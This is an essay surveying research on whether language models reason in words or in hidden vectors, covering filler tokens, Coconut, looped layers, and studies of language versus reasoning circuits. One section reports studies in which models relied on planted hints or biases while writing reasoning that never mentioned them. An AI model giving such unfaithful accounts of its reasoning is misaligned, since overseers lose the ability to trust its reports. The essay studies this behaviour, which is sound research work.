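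In a second task, the model had to count the pairs that add up to zero, but all the digits had been shifted by amounts that only the last token of the question revealed, so the model couldn't work on the problem while it read the list. It scored 78.7% when it answered at once, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written working.

The dots helped only when half of the training examples contained written working that listed the sum of every pair. When trained on dots alone, the model did no better than when it answered immediately. Nor did it learn to use the dots from written working in which each step depended on the results of earlier ones. The sums of the pairs don't depend on one another, so a model can compute them all at once, one at each dot. Dots let a model do more calculations in parallel, but not more in sequence. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves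 that a fixed number of layers with filler can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. So if the usual conjecture is right, no number of dots would let a model follow the cups through lists of every length.

The commercial models of that period, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, did not benefit from filler. Newer models do, without any training for it. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, counting before the answer raised Opus 4.5's score on competition maths from 45% to 51%, and repeating the question had a similar effect. The gains are larger on some other tasks. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop*, also from Redwood Research, reports that counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts together.

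*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and examined what they computed at the filler positions.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Recall one fact and add a number to it | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Recall two facts and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
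| Last letter of a name the model must first recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, numbers and letters in order worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question didn't help. A newer model, Kimi K2.5, could produce its own filler. When Brauer and colleagues told it not to reason in words, it wrote 25 counting tokens, and its score on the equations rose from 29% to 46%.

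The hidden states suggest that the model recalls facts during the filler, so the filler does more than change how the model treats the question, as any change of prompt can. For a question such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", the logit lens tends to show the first number (74) at the early dots and the second (6) at later ones. The sum appears in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model gets the answer wrong, both numbers usually still appear but the sum is missing.

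Brauer and colleagues also took pairs of questions that differed only in the fact to recall, and copied what attention reads at the dots from a run on the first question into a run on the second. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The content at the dots therefore affects the answer but usually doesn't determine it.

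These models evidently reason without writing the steps, but writing them still affects how the model works through a problem. Brauer and colleagues compared filler dots with written working on the chain of equations. An easy version would be ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, with the question "what is 3da − 79?" The successive values are 102, 81, 243 and 164. With dots, such values appear inside the model in the same order of depth as when it answers in a single pass, but spread over more positions. With written working, each value appears just before the model writes it.

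So the model seems to work out one step in its hidden states, write down the result and use what it wrote to take the next step, rather than finish the whole calculation before it starts to write.

### What written reasoning leaves out

The written steps may help produce the answer, but they often don't mention what decided it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions biased towards a certain kind of answer. The models followed the bias and wrote plausible reasoning that never mentioned it. Unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds, this reasoning came before the answer, so it could have influenced it.

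In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models trained to reason at length. They added a hint to a question and, when a model relied on the hint, checked whether its written reasoning mentioned it. According to Brauer and colleagues, the rate of mention was often below 20%, though it was much higher in some settings. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found that models can also justify answers after the fact on ordinary questions that compare two things, even when nobody has planted a bias.

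Results from later studies are more mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training, although the study used only hints about what the user believed. The paper also cites evidence that the private drafts some models write may be more faithful than the text they show. Researchers also test faithfulness by cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake or rewording it, and seeing whether the answer changes. Whether it does depends on the model and the task, so there is no single answer to how faithful written reasoning is.

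In the hint experiments, the model has been told the answer and doesn't need to work anything out, so it can write reasoning that has no effect on its answer. But a model tracking a long list of cup swaps would lack information it needs if it skipped the written rows. The low scores show that written reasoning can leave out a cause of the answer, but not that it has no effect when a problem requires many steps.

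They also don't show what form the missing cause took. A hint is made of words, and the model may have represented the hint's influence in a form it could easily have put into words.

### Coconut: a hidden state as the next input

A written reasoning step can carry only what fits into its tokens, and many of those tokens are there to make the sentence grammatical. *The Latent Space*, a survey by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), lists these among the main reasons for keeping reasoning in vectors. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, by Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), adds brain-imaging evidence that the language network is mostly quiet while people reason. This is weak evidence about models, since a network that learned from text might work best with text. But Hao and colleagues also built a system to test reasoning in vectors.

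They called it Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". It changes one thing about how a model runs:

ordinary writing: next input = the vector for the chosen token

Coconut: next input = the final hidden state

A marker after the question switches the model into this latent mode, and after a set number of steps another marker switches it back. Between the markers, the software feeds the top layer's output back into the bottom layer without choosing a token. Each step makes the computation deeper, as it does in a written chain of thought.

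The model learns this in stages. It first trains on questions with complete written reasoning. Next, one or two vectors replace the first written step, and the model must produce the remaining steps and the answer. Then vectors replace the second step too, and so on until only the answer is left in words. Training rewards the model for getting the remaining words right, but doesn't require the vectors to encode the steps they replaced.

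This looks a little like Vygotsky's account of speech moving inwards, although inner speech in his sense still has words that a person can usually repeat aloud. A Coconut vector may not correspond to any sentence.

Hao and colleagues ran three tests of Coconut on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. One test, GSM8k, consists of school maths problems. The other two use invented words so that the model can't rely on facts from its training. In one of these, ProsQA, the model might be told that Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus and every brimpus is a lempus, along with many irrelevant facts, and then have to choose whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus.

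| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's stages, but with pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |

Reasoning in vectors did much better than written reasoning on ProsQA but worse on maths. It was also much shorter. On ProsQA, Coconut used about 14 tokens and vectors per question, compared with 49 tokens for written reasoning.

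The fourth row makes the ProsQA result less impressive. Pause tokens are filler that carries nothing from one step to the next, yet they did almost as well as the vectors. Most of the gain seems to come from gradually removing the written steps rather than from the vectors. But on maths the vectors beat the pause tokens by ten points, which is better evidence that the model used what the vectors contained.

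Without written reasoning to learn from, Coconut did no better than a model that gave only the answer (last row). So the model learned to use its vectors with the help of written sentences, even though the vectors themselves may not contain any.

### Several options in one vector

Hao and colleagues make a more ambitious claim about ProsQA: a vector can keep several paths open, so the model explores them side by side and drops those that fail. Computer scientists call this a *breadth-first search*. A written step, by contrast, commits the model to one path. If the model writes "Tom is a terpus" and that path is a dead end, it often invents a link to get out.

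To see what a vector contained, the researchers made the model return to words early and recorded how likely it was to name each concept next. In one problem, "lempus" was the most likely concept after one vector, but its probability was only 0.33, and three other concepts remained candidates. After the second vector, the model gave a probability of 0.87 to "rorpus", which was on a different branch and which it could not have reached by following only "lempus".

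The probabilities show that the model had not settled on one path, but they don't show that it was searching through several. The final hidden state of any language model determines the scores for every token, so it always holds several options in this sense. In ordinary writing, the software picks one token and discards the others, while Coconut passes them on. It is unclear whether the model then uses them, and it may not need to, since the version with pause tokens received no vectors from earlier steps and still solved 96.6% of the problems. A better test would remove one option from a vector and see whether the model stopped exploring that path. Theoretical work by Hanlin Zhu and others does show that a vector can hold many paths at once, and that this is more efficient than writing for some problems.

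### Running the same layers again

A model can repeat some of its layers before it produces a token, instead of feeding the final state back as a new input. Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* describes such a model, built in 2025 by Tom Goldstein's team at the University of Maryland. It has 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers. Two process the input, four can repeat as often as necessary, and two produce the output. If the four repeatable layers run 25 times, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 25 + 2 = 104 layers.

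The model stops repeating its layers when its hidden states stop changing much, so it can run longer on some problems than on others. It took about 3.5 more repetitions on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school maths, although nobody had trained it to do so. On elementary maths it scored about 28%, against 4% for OLMo-7B, an earlier model with twice as many parameters. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the comparison doesn't show how the model would do if it wrote its steps out instead.

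In theory, a model that works in vectors can solve some problems in far fewer steps than one that writes. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that a transformer can solve problems that are probably outside TC⁰ if the number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The same number of written steps would not be enough. In the example of the cups, about ten repetitions could combine 1,000 swaps by pairing them, then pairing the results, and so on, while a written chain would normally go through the swaps one at a time.

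### Whether the vectors do the work

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) tested whether a chess-playing model used its latent steps. He trained Qwen3-14B to explain its moves in five written sections and then replaced the sections with vectors, as in Coconut. He then used reinforcement learning to reward legal and good moves. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%, and false announcements of checkmate disappeared, but the quality of the moves did not improve. A version that reasoned in words reached 52%, though the difference could easily be chance if he tested both on only 100 positions, as he did with an earlier version.

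He then replaced the vectors with random noise of the same size, or with one fixed vector for every position, and neither change affected how often the moves were legal. Removing the vectors reduced the share of legal moves slightly. Only replacing them with zeros reduced it sharply, and a row of zeros is unlike anything in the model's training. If the vectors had held a plan for the position on the board, noise should have destroyed it. Kshirsagar concludes that training on latent steps had improved the model's parameters, and that the steps themselves contributed little when it chose a move.

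This is an unreviewed study of one model by one person, and the legality of moves may be a poor measure of reasoning. A model can check that a bishop moves diagonally without planning ahead. Since the quality of the moves never improved, there may have been no multi-step reasoning for the vectors to carry. The result agrees with the ProsQA result and is consistent with Coconut's maths score, where vectors did better than pauses. It means a gain from latent training isn't enough to show that a model reasons in its latent steps.

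Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues (2026) raise similar doubts in *MUX*, citing studies in which latent steps turned out to be placeholders or shortcuts, especially in methods like Coconut that don't specify what each vector should contain.

### Where words still win

Coconut helped less when Hao and colleagues tried it on larger models. On school maths, it raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 26.0% without written reasoning to 31.7%, and the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 42.2% to 43.6%. They suspect that larger models have trained so much on language that switching to vectors is harder for them.

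*A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning in words with reasoning in vectors, using models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and five sets of maths problems. In the vector version, each latent step is a mixture of learned vectors, of which the smaller model has about 12,000 and the larger about 25,000. These start as the vectors for common tokens and change during training. The written version was also trained with reinforcement learning.

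| Model | Reasoning | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Words | 61.3% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Vectors | 57.3% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Words | 32.6% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Vectors | 26.6% | 60.7% |

Reasoning in words was more likely to give the right answer on the first attempt, but reasoning in vectors produced more varied attempts, so at least one was more likely to succeed. An earlier method, which mixes the vectors of actual tokens, matched words on a single attempt and beat them over 32 attempts. Staying close to the vocabulary therefore seems to have improved accuracy, while moving away from it made the attempts more varied.

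Words also have a practical advantage in reinforcement learning. The usual method makes a model more likely to repeat the tokens that led to a right answer, but a reasoning step in vectors has no tokens to reinforce. Kshirsagar mentions two groups who found that such training did little for models that reason in vectors. Koriagin and colleagues worked around this by adding random noise to each step, which let them calculate how likely the step was.

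Luke Zettlemoyer, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, gave a broader reason for caution. He told Quanta Magazine that text contains many patterns of reasoning that a model can copy, and that a model reasoning without text may find useless patterns.

MUX is an attempt to keep the guidance that words provide by training each vector to represent a short stretch of written reasoning as a weighted sum of its tokens. The weights have to differ by position, because with equal weights the sum for "3 + 3" would record two 3s and a plus sign but not their order. With weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, "3" totals 5/7 and "+" totals 2/7. Only the first and third weights add up to 5/7, so someone could recover the order exactly.

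Suleymanzade and colleagues report that MUX beat other latent methods in all 32 of their maths comparisons and beat written reasoning on two tests that require search. If "3 + 3" can be recovered from a trained vector, someone who believes that thinking requires words could fairly say that the model is still using words, only several at a time.

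## What a machine gains by learning from text

Coconut reasons in vectors, but it began as GPT-2, which had learned from text. Daniel Dennett would probably have thought this mattered, because he suggested in 1996 that adding language to a mind may make it so different from a mind without language that "calling them both minds is a mistake". He was comparing people with other animals, and nobody could test the idea by adding language to a mind that lacked it. Training a language model is the nearest thing to that experiment so far. Engineers start with an untrained general-purpose network, give it an enormous amount of text, and get a system that can reason about almost any subject.

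### An argument from compression

Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, argues that the result supports Dennett. He begins with *domain-general reasoning*, the ability to draw sensible conclusions about most of the things people reason about, such as causes, numbers, places and other people's aims, and to combine them when necessary. For example, he asked GPT-4o what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch shorter than the rest. It answered that the roll would move towards the short leg and might fall off the edge unless friction or an obstacle stopped it. This is a reasonable everyday prediction if the roll is lying on its side, and the model is unlikely to have memorised it.

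According to Rothschild, no AI system does this kind of thing well unless it has trained extensively on language. Programs that learned without text can recognise faces or play Go better than any human, but each handles only a narrow range of tasks. A program may need hundreds of hours of practice to play one video game well, while a person needs far less, presumably because she already knows much about how objects and opponents behave.

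Rothschild's explanation is that language leaves out most of what doesn't matter. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up about 200 bits, while a 15-second video of the theft at video-call quality takes up about 12 million. The video also shows the thief's clothes and how he broke the lock, but the owner doesn't need these details to conclude that she will have to walk home. A system that reasons from the video must first find the theft among these details, whereas the sentence contains little else. Rothschild's slogan is that natural language makes general inference "computationally tractable".

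A large network can in principle approximate almost any well-behaved function, whatever data it learns from, but it is hard to find a good one with the data and computing power available. Language helps because it is compact and can also describe nearly anything, whereas chess notation is extremely compact but can describe only chess.

The comparison in bits exaggerates the advantage. One frame of a video is usually almost the same as the next, so a good predictor has much less to work out than the file size suggests. Rothschild acknowledges that the probabilities of the possible continuations matter, rather than their number. He also says that a program never trained on language would prove him wrong if, for example, it could continue videos in ways that required reasoning about causes, people and numbers, or if it learned new games as quickly as people do.

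### Concepts that nobody has to reinvent

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, also attribute much of the benefit to compactness, but they stress that speakers inherit these compact descriptions. Few people, if any, could invent number words alone, yet children readily learn them. Every vocabulary contains thousands of distinctions that earlier speakers worked out and passed on. A network that becomes good at predicting text has to learn these distinctions, and with them much of how people understand the world.

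A network is hardly systematic before training, but a trained language model that can interpret "Mary loves John" can usually interpret "John loves Mary" too. It can also often work out what a speaker implies. Many theorists had thought that a learner needed such abilities before it could acquire language. Fodor, for example, attributed systematicity to an inner language that children have before they learn their first word.

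The rest of their evidence comes from people, including the homesigners who struggled with exact numbers. In experiments, adults learn categories more easily when the parts are easy to name, and they find rules harder to learn while doing a task that interferes with language. Lupyan and Emily Ward found in 2013 that hearing a word could make people see an object that would otherwise have been invisible.

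These experiments are good evidence for the assistance claim, but they don't show that general reasoning depends on language, because their subjects could all think before the experimenters gave them a word or took one away. Lupyan and colleagues say the most direct test would compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. They predict that networks trained without language could develop the sort of intelligence animals have, but would struggle with analogies, sophisticated reasoning about other minds, and learning a wide range of skills unrelated to survival.

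### What text contains besides language

Text also records what people have thought. Fedorenko and colleagues hold that language reflects the sophistication of human thinking and does not produce it. If they are right, a network that learns from text may be recovering human thought from what people wrote. The Othello model similarly recovered the state of the board from lists of moves. Its success does not show that Othello players think in lists of moves, or that they need to write moves down to play well.

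Rothschild concedes part of this, noting that a model cannot learn a language from text without also learning a great deal about the world, and that it receives its abstractions more or less ready-made. So the benefit could come from the information rather than the language. Researchers could give a model language with little information by training it on grammatical sentences with almost no content. It is much harder to see how they could give it the information without language, since there is no other record of what people know about law, history or one another's motives. This is strong reason to think language matters for acquiring such knowledge, whatever form the knowledge takes once acquired.

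People have senses, bodies and whatever evolution has built into their brains. Language models have none of these, but they are trained on far more text than any person could read. Infants can reason about objects, agents and causes before they have any words, and animals can do so without ever having them. A model may therefore depend on language to learn things that a child learns by watching and touching.

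*For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, a September 2026 article on the French site Alliancy, quotes LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. But he agrees with Rothschild that a network can learn a lot by predicting the next word and much less by predicting the next frame of a video. Rothschild quotes a slide from one of LeCun's lectures, which says that "generative prediction only works for text and other discrete modalities".

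Rothschild thinks this shows how well language suits inference, while LeCun thinks that predicting every detail of a video is the wrong task. V-JEPA 2, a system from Meta that follows LeCun's approach, fills in missing parts of a video in an abstract code it has learned, so it doesn't have to predict where every leaf on a tree will be. If such a system came to reason well about many subjects, Rothschild would still be right that inference needs abstraction, but wrong that the abstraction has to come from language. In May 2026, Rothschild wrote that V-JEPA 2 and similar systems deserved discussion but would probably not change his basic argument.

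AlphaZero was trained without text and plans extremely well in chess, so some kinds of planning don't require text. But Rothschild's claim is about human breadth, and systems trained without text have not shown that a machine can acquire that breadth without it.

### Learning from pictures, with and without captions

Vision research comes closest to the comparison that Lupyan and colleagues want. CLIP, a method from OpenAI, trains a network to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. DINO, a method from Meta, uses only pictures and trains a network to give similar vectors to different views of the same picture. When engineers attached these networks to language models to answer questions about pictures, the CLIP networks usually did better. Many people credited the captions, but the CLIP networks had also trained on far more pictures.

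In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues, including LeCun (2025), removed this difference by training both kinds of network on the same two billion pictures from the web. Only the CLIP networks also got the captions. The networks ranged from one to seven billion parameters. The researchers then attached each network to a copy of Llama 3 and tested the combined model on 16 sets of questions.

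CLIP improved little beyond three billion parameters, while the networks trained only on pictures kept improving and had a higher average score from five billion parameters upwards. CLIP's main advantage was in reading text and charts. The largest picture-only network caught up on these tasks too, after training on eight billion pictures, counting repeats. The picture-only networks needed varied pictures to improve with size. When Fan and colleagues trained them on ImageNet, a much smaller standard collection, the larger ones did no better than the smaller ones.

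Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, made a similar comparison, using the same architecture, pictures and training settings for both methods. The CLIP network's vectors depended more on the kind of object in a picture and on any writing in it, while the DINO network's depended more on colour and style. CLIP did better on questions that involved a lot of text, and DINO did slightly better on those that mainly required looking carefully.

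A network therefore seems to learn from captions to sort pictures by the categories people name, much as the nonsense names helped people sort aliens. With enough pictures, a large network can do about as well without captions. But these results are about seeing rather than reasoning. In Fan and colleagues' study, Llama 3 wrote every answer, so the complete system had learned from a lot of text. Even the picture-only networks had seen words, because pictures from the web contain signs, labels and charts, and training on a higher proportion of such pictures made the networks better at reading. Neither study compared a system that had learned from language with one that had not on analogies or mistaken beliefs, where Lupyan and colleagues expect the largest difference.

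### Fluency and reasoning

A system can write well and reason badly. Rothschild imagines a "fluent idiot" that produces grammatical and vaguely relevant sentences. Asked why American states have different birds as mascots, it replies that birds build nests in many states. It has what Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, call *formal linguistic competence*, the ability to get the form of language right, including grammar, word formation and the ordinary meanings of words. It lacks *functional linguistic competence*, the ability to use language to do things in the world, which draws on logic, general knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. In people, the brain's language network handles formal competence, while functional competence relies heavily on other areas.

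Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues judged the models of the time to be strong in formal competence but much weaker at functional tasks. That no longer describes the best models well. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. A little over a year earlier, the best score was about 5%, on an earlier version of the set.

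Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 bear more directly on Rothschild's argument. The test is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Rothschild said that he would be refuted if a system without language learned new games quickly. Astra can now do something like this, but it learned from text, as he would expect.

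Even a model that becomes good at both kinds of competence may acquire them at different times. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) followed one model through training. The model's text became grammatically acceptable fairly suddenly, after between 5 and 13 billion tokens, but its scores on school mathematics, general knowledge and common sense did not change in step. Since training often continues for trillions of tokens, a model can learn to write well-formed sentences very early in training.

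Models' reasoning also improves through training other than text prediction. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, attribute much of the recent improvement to intensive training after the prediction stage. Rewarding a model for correct answers can teach it things that were never written down. Lupyan and colleagues reply that this later training works only because the model has already learned so much from text. This is plausible, but even if they are right, learning from text explains only part of the models' reasoning.

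### Separate parts for language and reasoning

If grammar and reasoning are different abilities, they may use different parts of a model. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, looked for such parts with a localizer task, which brain-imaging researchers use to find the human language network. They gave 18 models 240 sentences and 240 strings of nonsense words, and treated each number in the hidden state after each layer as a unit. Each model's "language units" were the 1% that responded most strongly to sentences compared with nonsense. Like the human language network, these units responded more to ordinary sentences than to arithmetic or computer code.

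Switching off the language units in ten of the models had drastic effects. Llama 3.1 normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", and it still did so when an equal number of randomly chosen units were switched off. With its language units switched off, it wrote "of An O of An O of". Switching off as little as 0.125 per cent of a model's units lowered its scores on grammar tests.

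The researchers looked for mathematical reasoning units by comparing hard sums with easy ones, and for social reasoning units by comparing stories about mistaken beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. This worked much less reliably, with only three of ten models showing the expected pattern for mathematics and four for beliefs. The models were fairly small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and larger ones might be more specialised.

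This experiment can't reproduce what happened to S.A., who had lost his grammar but could still understand a task when Varley explained it with gestures and drawings. A text-only model can receive a question only in words, and AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that without its language units it can't do anything it is asked to do in words. Its failure therefore doesn't show whether it could still have reasoned.

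Hanna and colleagues compared *circuits* for five formal and five functional tasks in five models. A circuit is a small set of connections that can do a task almost as well as the whole model, even when all the other connections carry signals from a different question. The formal circuits shared few connections with the functional ones, but they also shared few with one another, so there was no single language circuit. However, circuits for formal tasks did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, which suggests some division between the two kinds.

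Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tested whether the division between circuits follows the wording of a task or the ability it requires. The five models they studied used similar circuits to calculate "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three". They used a different circuit when they only had to spell out the same expression in words, so arithmetic in these models involves more than handling number words.

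They also compared how models work out which part of 6 + 2 * 5 to calculate first with how they find the innermost phrase of a short sentence, and found that the models used largely separate circuits for the two tasks. Watumull argues that one faculty builds the structure of both sentences and sums. The result is only weak evidence against him, even for models, because the sentence task required them to give the "head word of the lowest constituent", which tests whether a model can apply a linguist's terms. A model could build the structure of a sentence without being able to answer.

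Han, Andreas, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, made the largest comparison, with 46 tasks and six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they wrote pairs of questions with a small difference that changed the answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated how much each neuron in the multilayer perceptrons contributed to the change and selected the top 0.1%. Two tasks of the same kind shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, while tasks of different kinds shared 3.0%.

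They also disabled the top neurons for one task and tested the model on the others.

| Neurons disabled | Loss of accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Loss of accuracy on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Mathematics, logic and code | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The groups could just reflect vocabulary, since questions about physics mention objects and questions about people mention feelings. Han and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, which represents the meanings of such words but could not do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 had a division between language and everything else, but not between the three kinds of reasoning. The division between kinds of reasoning therefore seems to depend on being able to solve the problems.

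The first row of the table appears to contradict AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose models could do nothing in words without their language units. The results probably differ because the researchers chose the units differently. Han and colleagues looked for neurons that affect whether the model chooses, for example, "is" or "are". This method misses neurons that help the model understand a question in general, because they behave much the same for both members of a pair. The result therefore shows that choosing a verb form and choosing the answer to a sum depend on different neurons, but not that a model can reason without the neurons it uses to understand language.

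Resemblance to the brain doesn't reliably show what a part of a model does. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that language units predicted activity in the human language network better than random units did, at least when the comparison used few units. But Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, found that brain-like parts may contribute little to the answer. They recorded brain activity from people completing patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B, and gave 17 models the same patterns in words or symbols. They then ranked each model's *attention heads*, the parts of attention that each move information in their own way, by how closely they matched the recordings.

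Removing the most brain-like attention heads lowered accuracy by up to 13 percentage points more than removing random ones, and removing the heads with the most effect on the answer lowered it by up to 43 points more. One common type of brain-like head attended to whichever symbol stood out, as people's eyes did, but removing these heads did less damage than removing heads at random. The study did not compare language with reasoning, but it shows why researchers need to switch off a part before they say what it contributes.

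### Learning from language without thinking in it

Lupyan and colleagues object to using separate circuits as evidence that reasoning is independent of language. A language model may well use different circuits to diagnose patients than to make verbs agree. But it learned medicine from text, so it would be a mistake to say that its ability to diagnose had nothing to do with language.

They are right about how the model acquired the ability, but that doesn't settle what form its reasoning takes. They acknowledge that the influence of language on thinking and perception doesn't imply that people think or perceive *in* language. Their disagreement with Fedorenko and colleagues is therefore narrower than it seems. Both sides could accept that people learn a great deal through language and that much mature reasoning happens outside the language network, but they would still disagree about how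 much words help adults while they are thinking.

Rothschild goes further and calls natural language a medium of thought, at least for current AI systems. His argument about compression explains why a network can learn so much from text, but it doesn't establish that the network thinks in language before it writes a word. At that stage, inference takes place in hidden states, which are far less compact than words. Claude 3.5 Haiku used many of the same features to find the opposite of "small" in three languages, which is hard to explain if it was thinking in any one of them.

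The argument works better for a chain of thought, because its steps do pass through words. Rothschild says the success of models that reason at length supports his view. He gets some further support from the maths tests in which models answered correctly on the first attempt more often when they reasoned in words than when they reasoned in vectors, though models have had far more practice with words.

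A model that takes pictures as well as text would allow a better test. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest checking whether the reasoning units of such models respond to problems that contain no words. Researchers could also switch off the language units and then present a problem entirely in pictures, as Varley did with S.A. If the model still solved it, it would be reasoning without language, even though it had learned to reason largely through language. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the units that respond most to sentences may also carry information the model needs to understand pictures.
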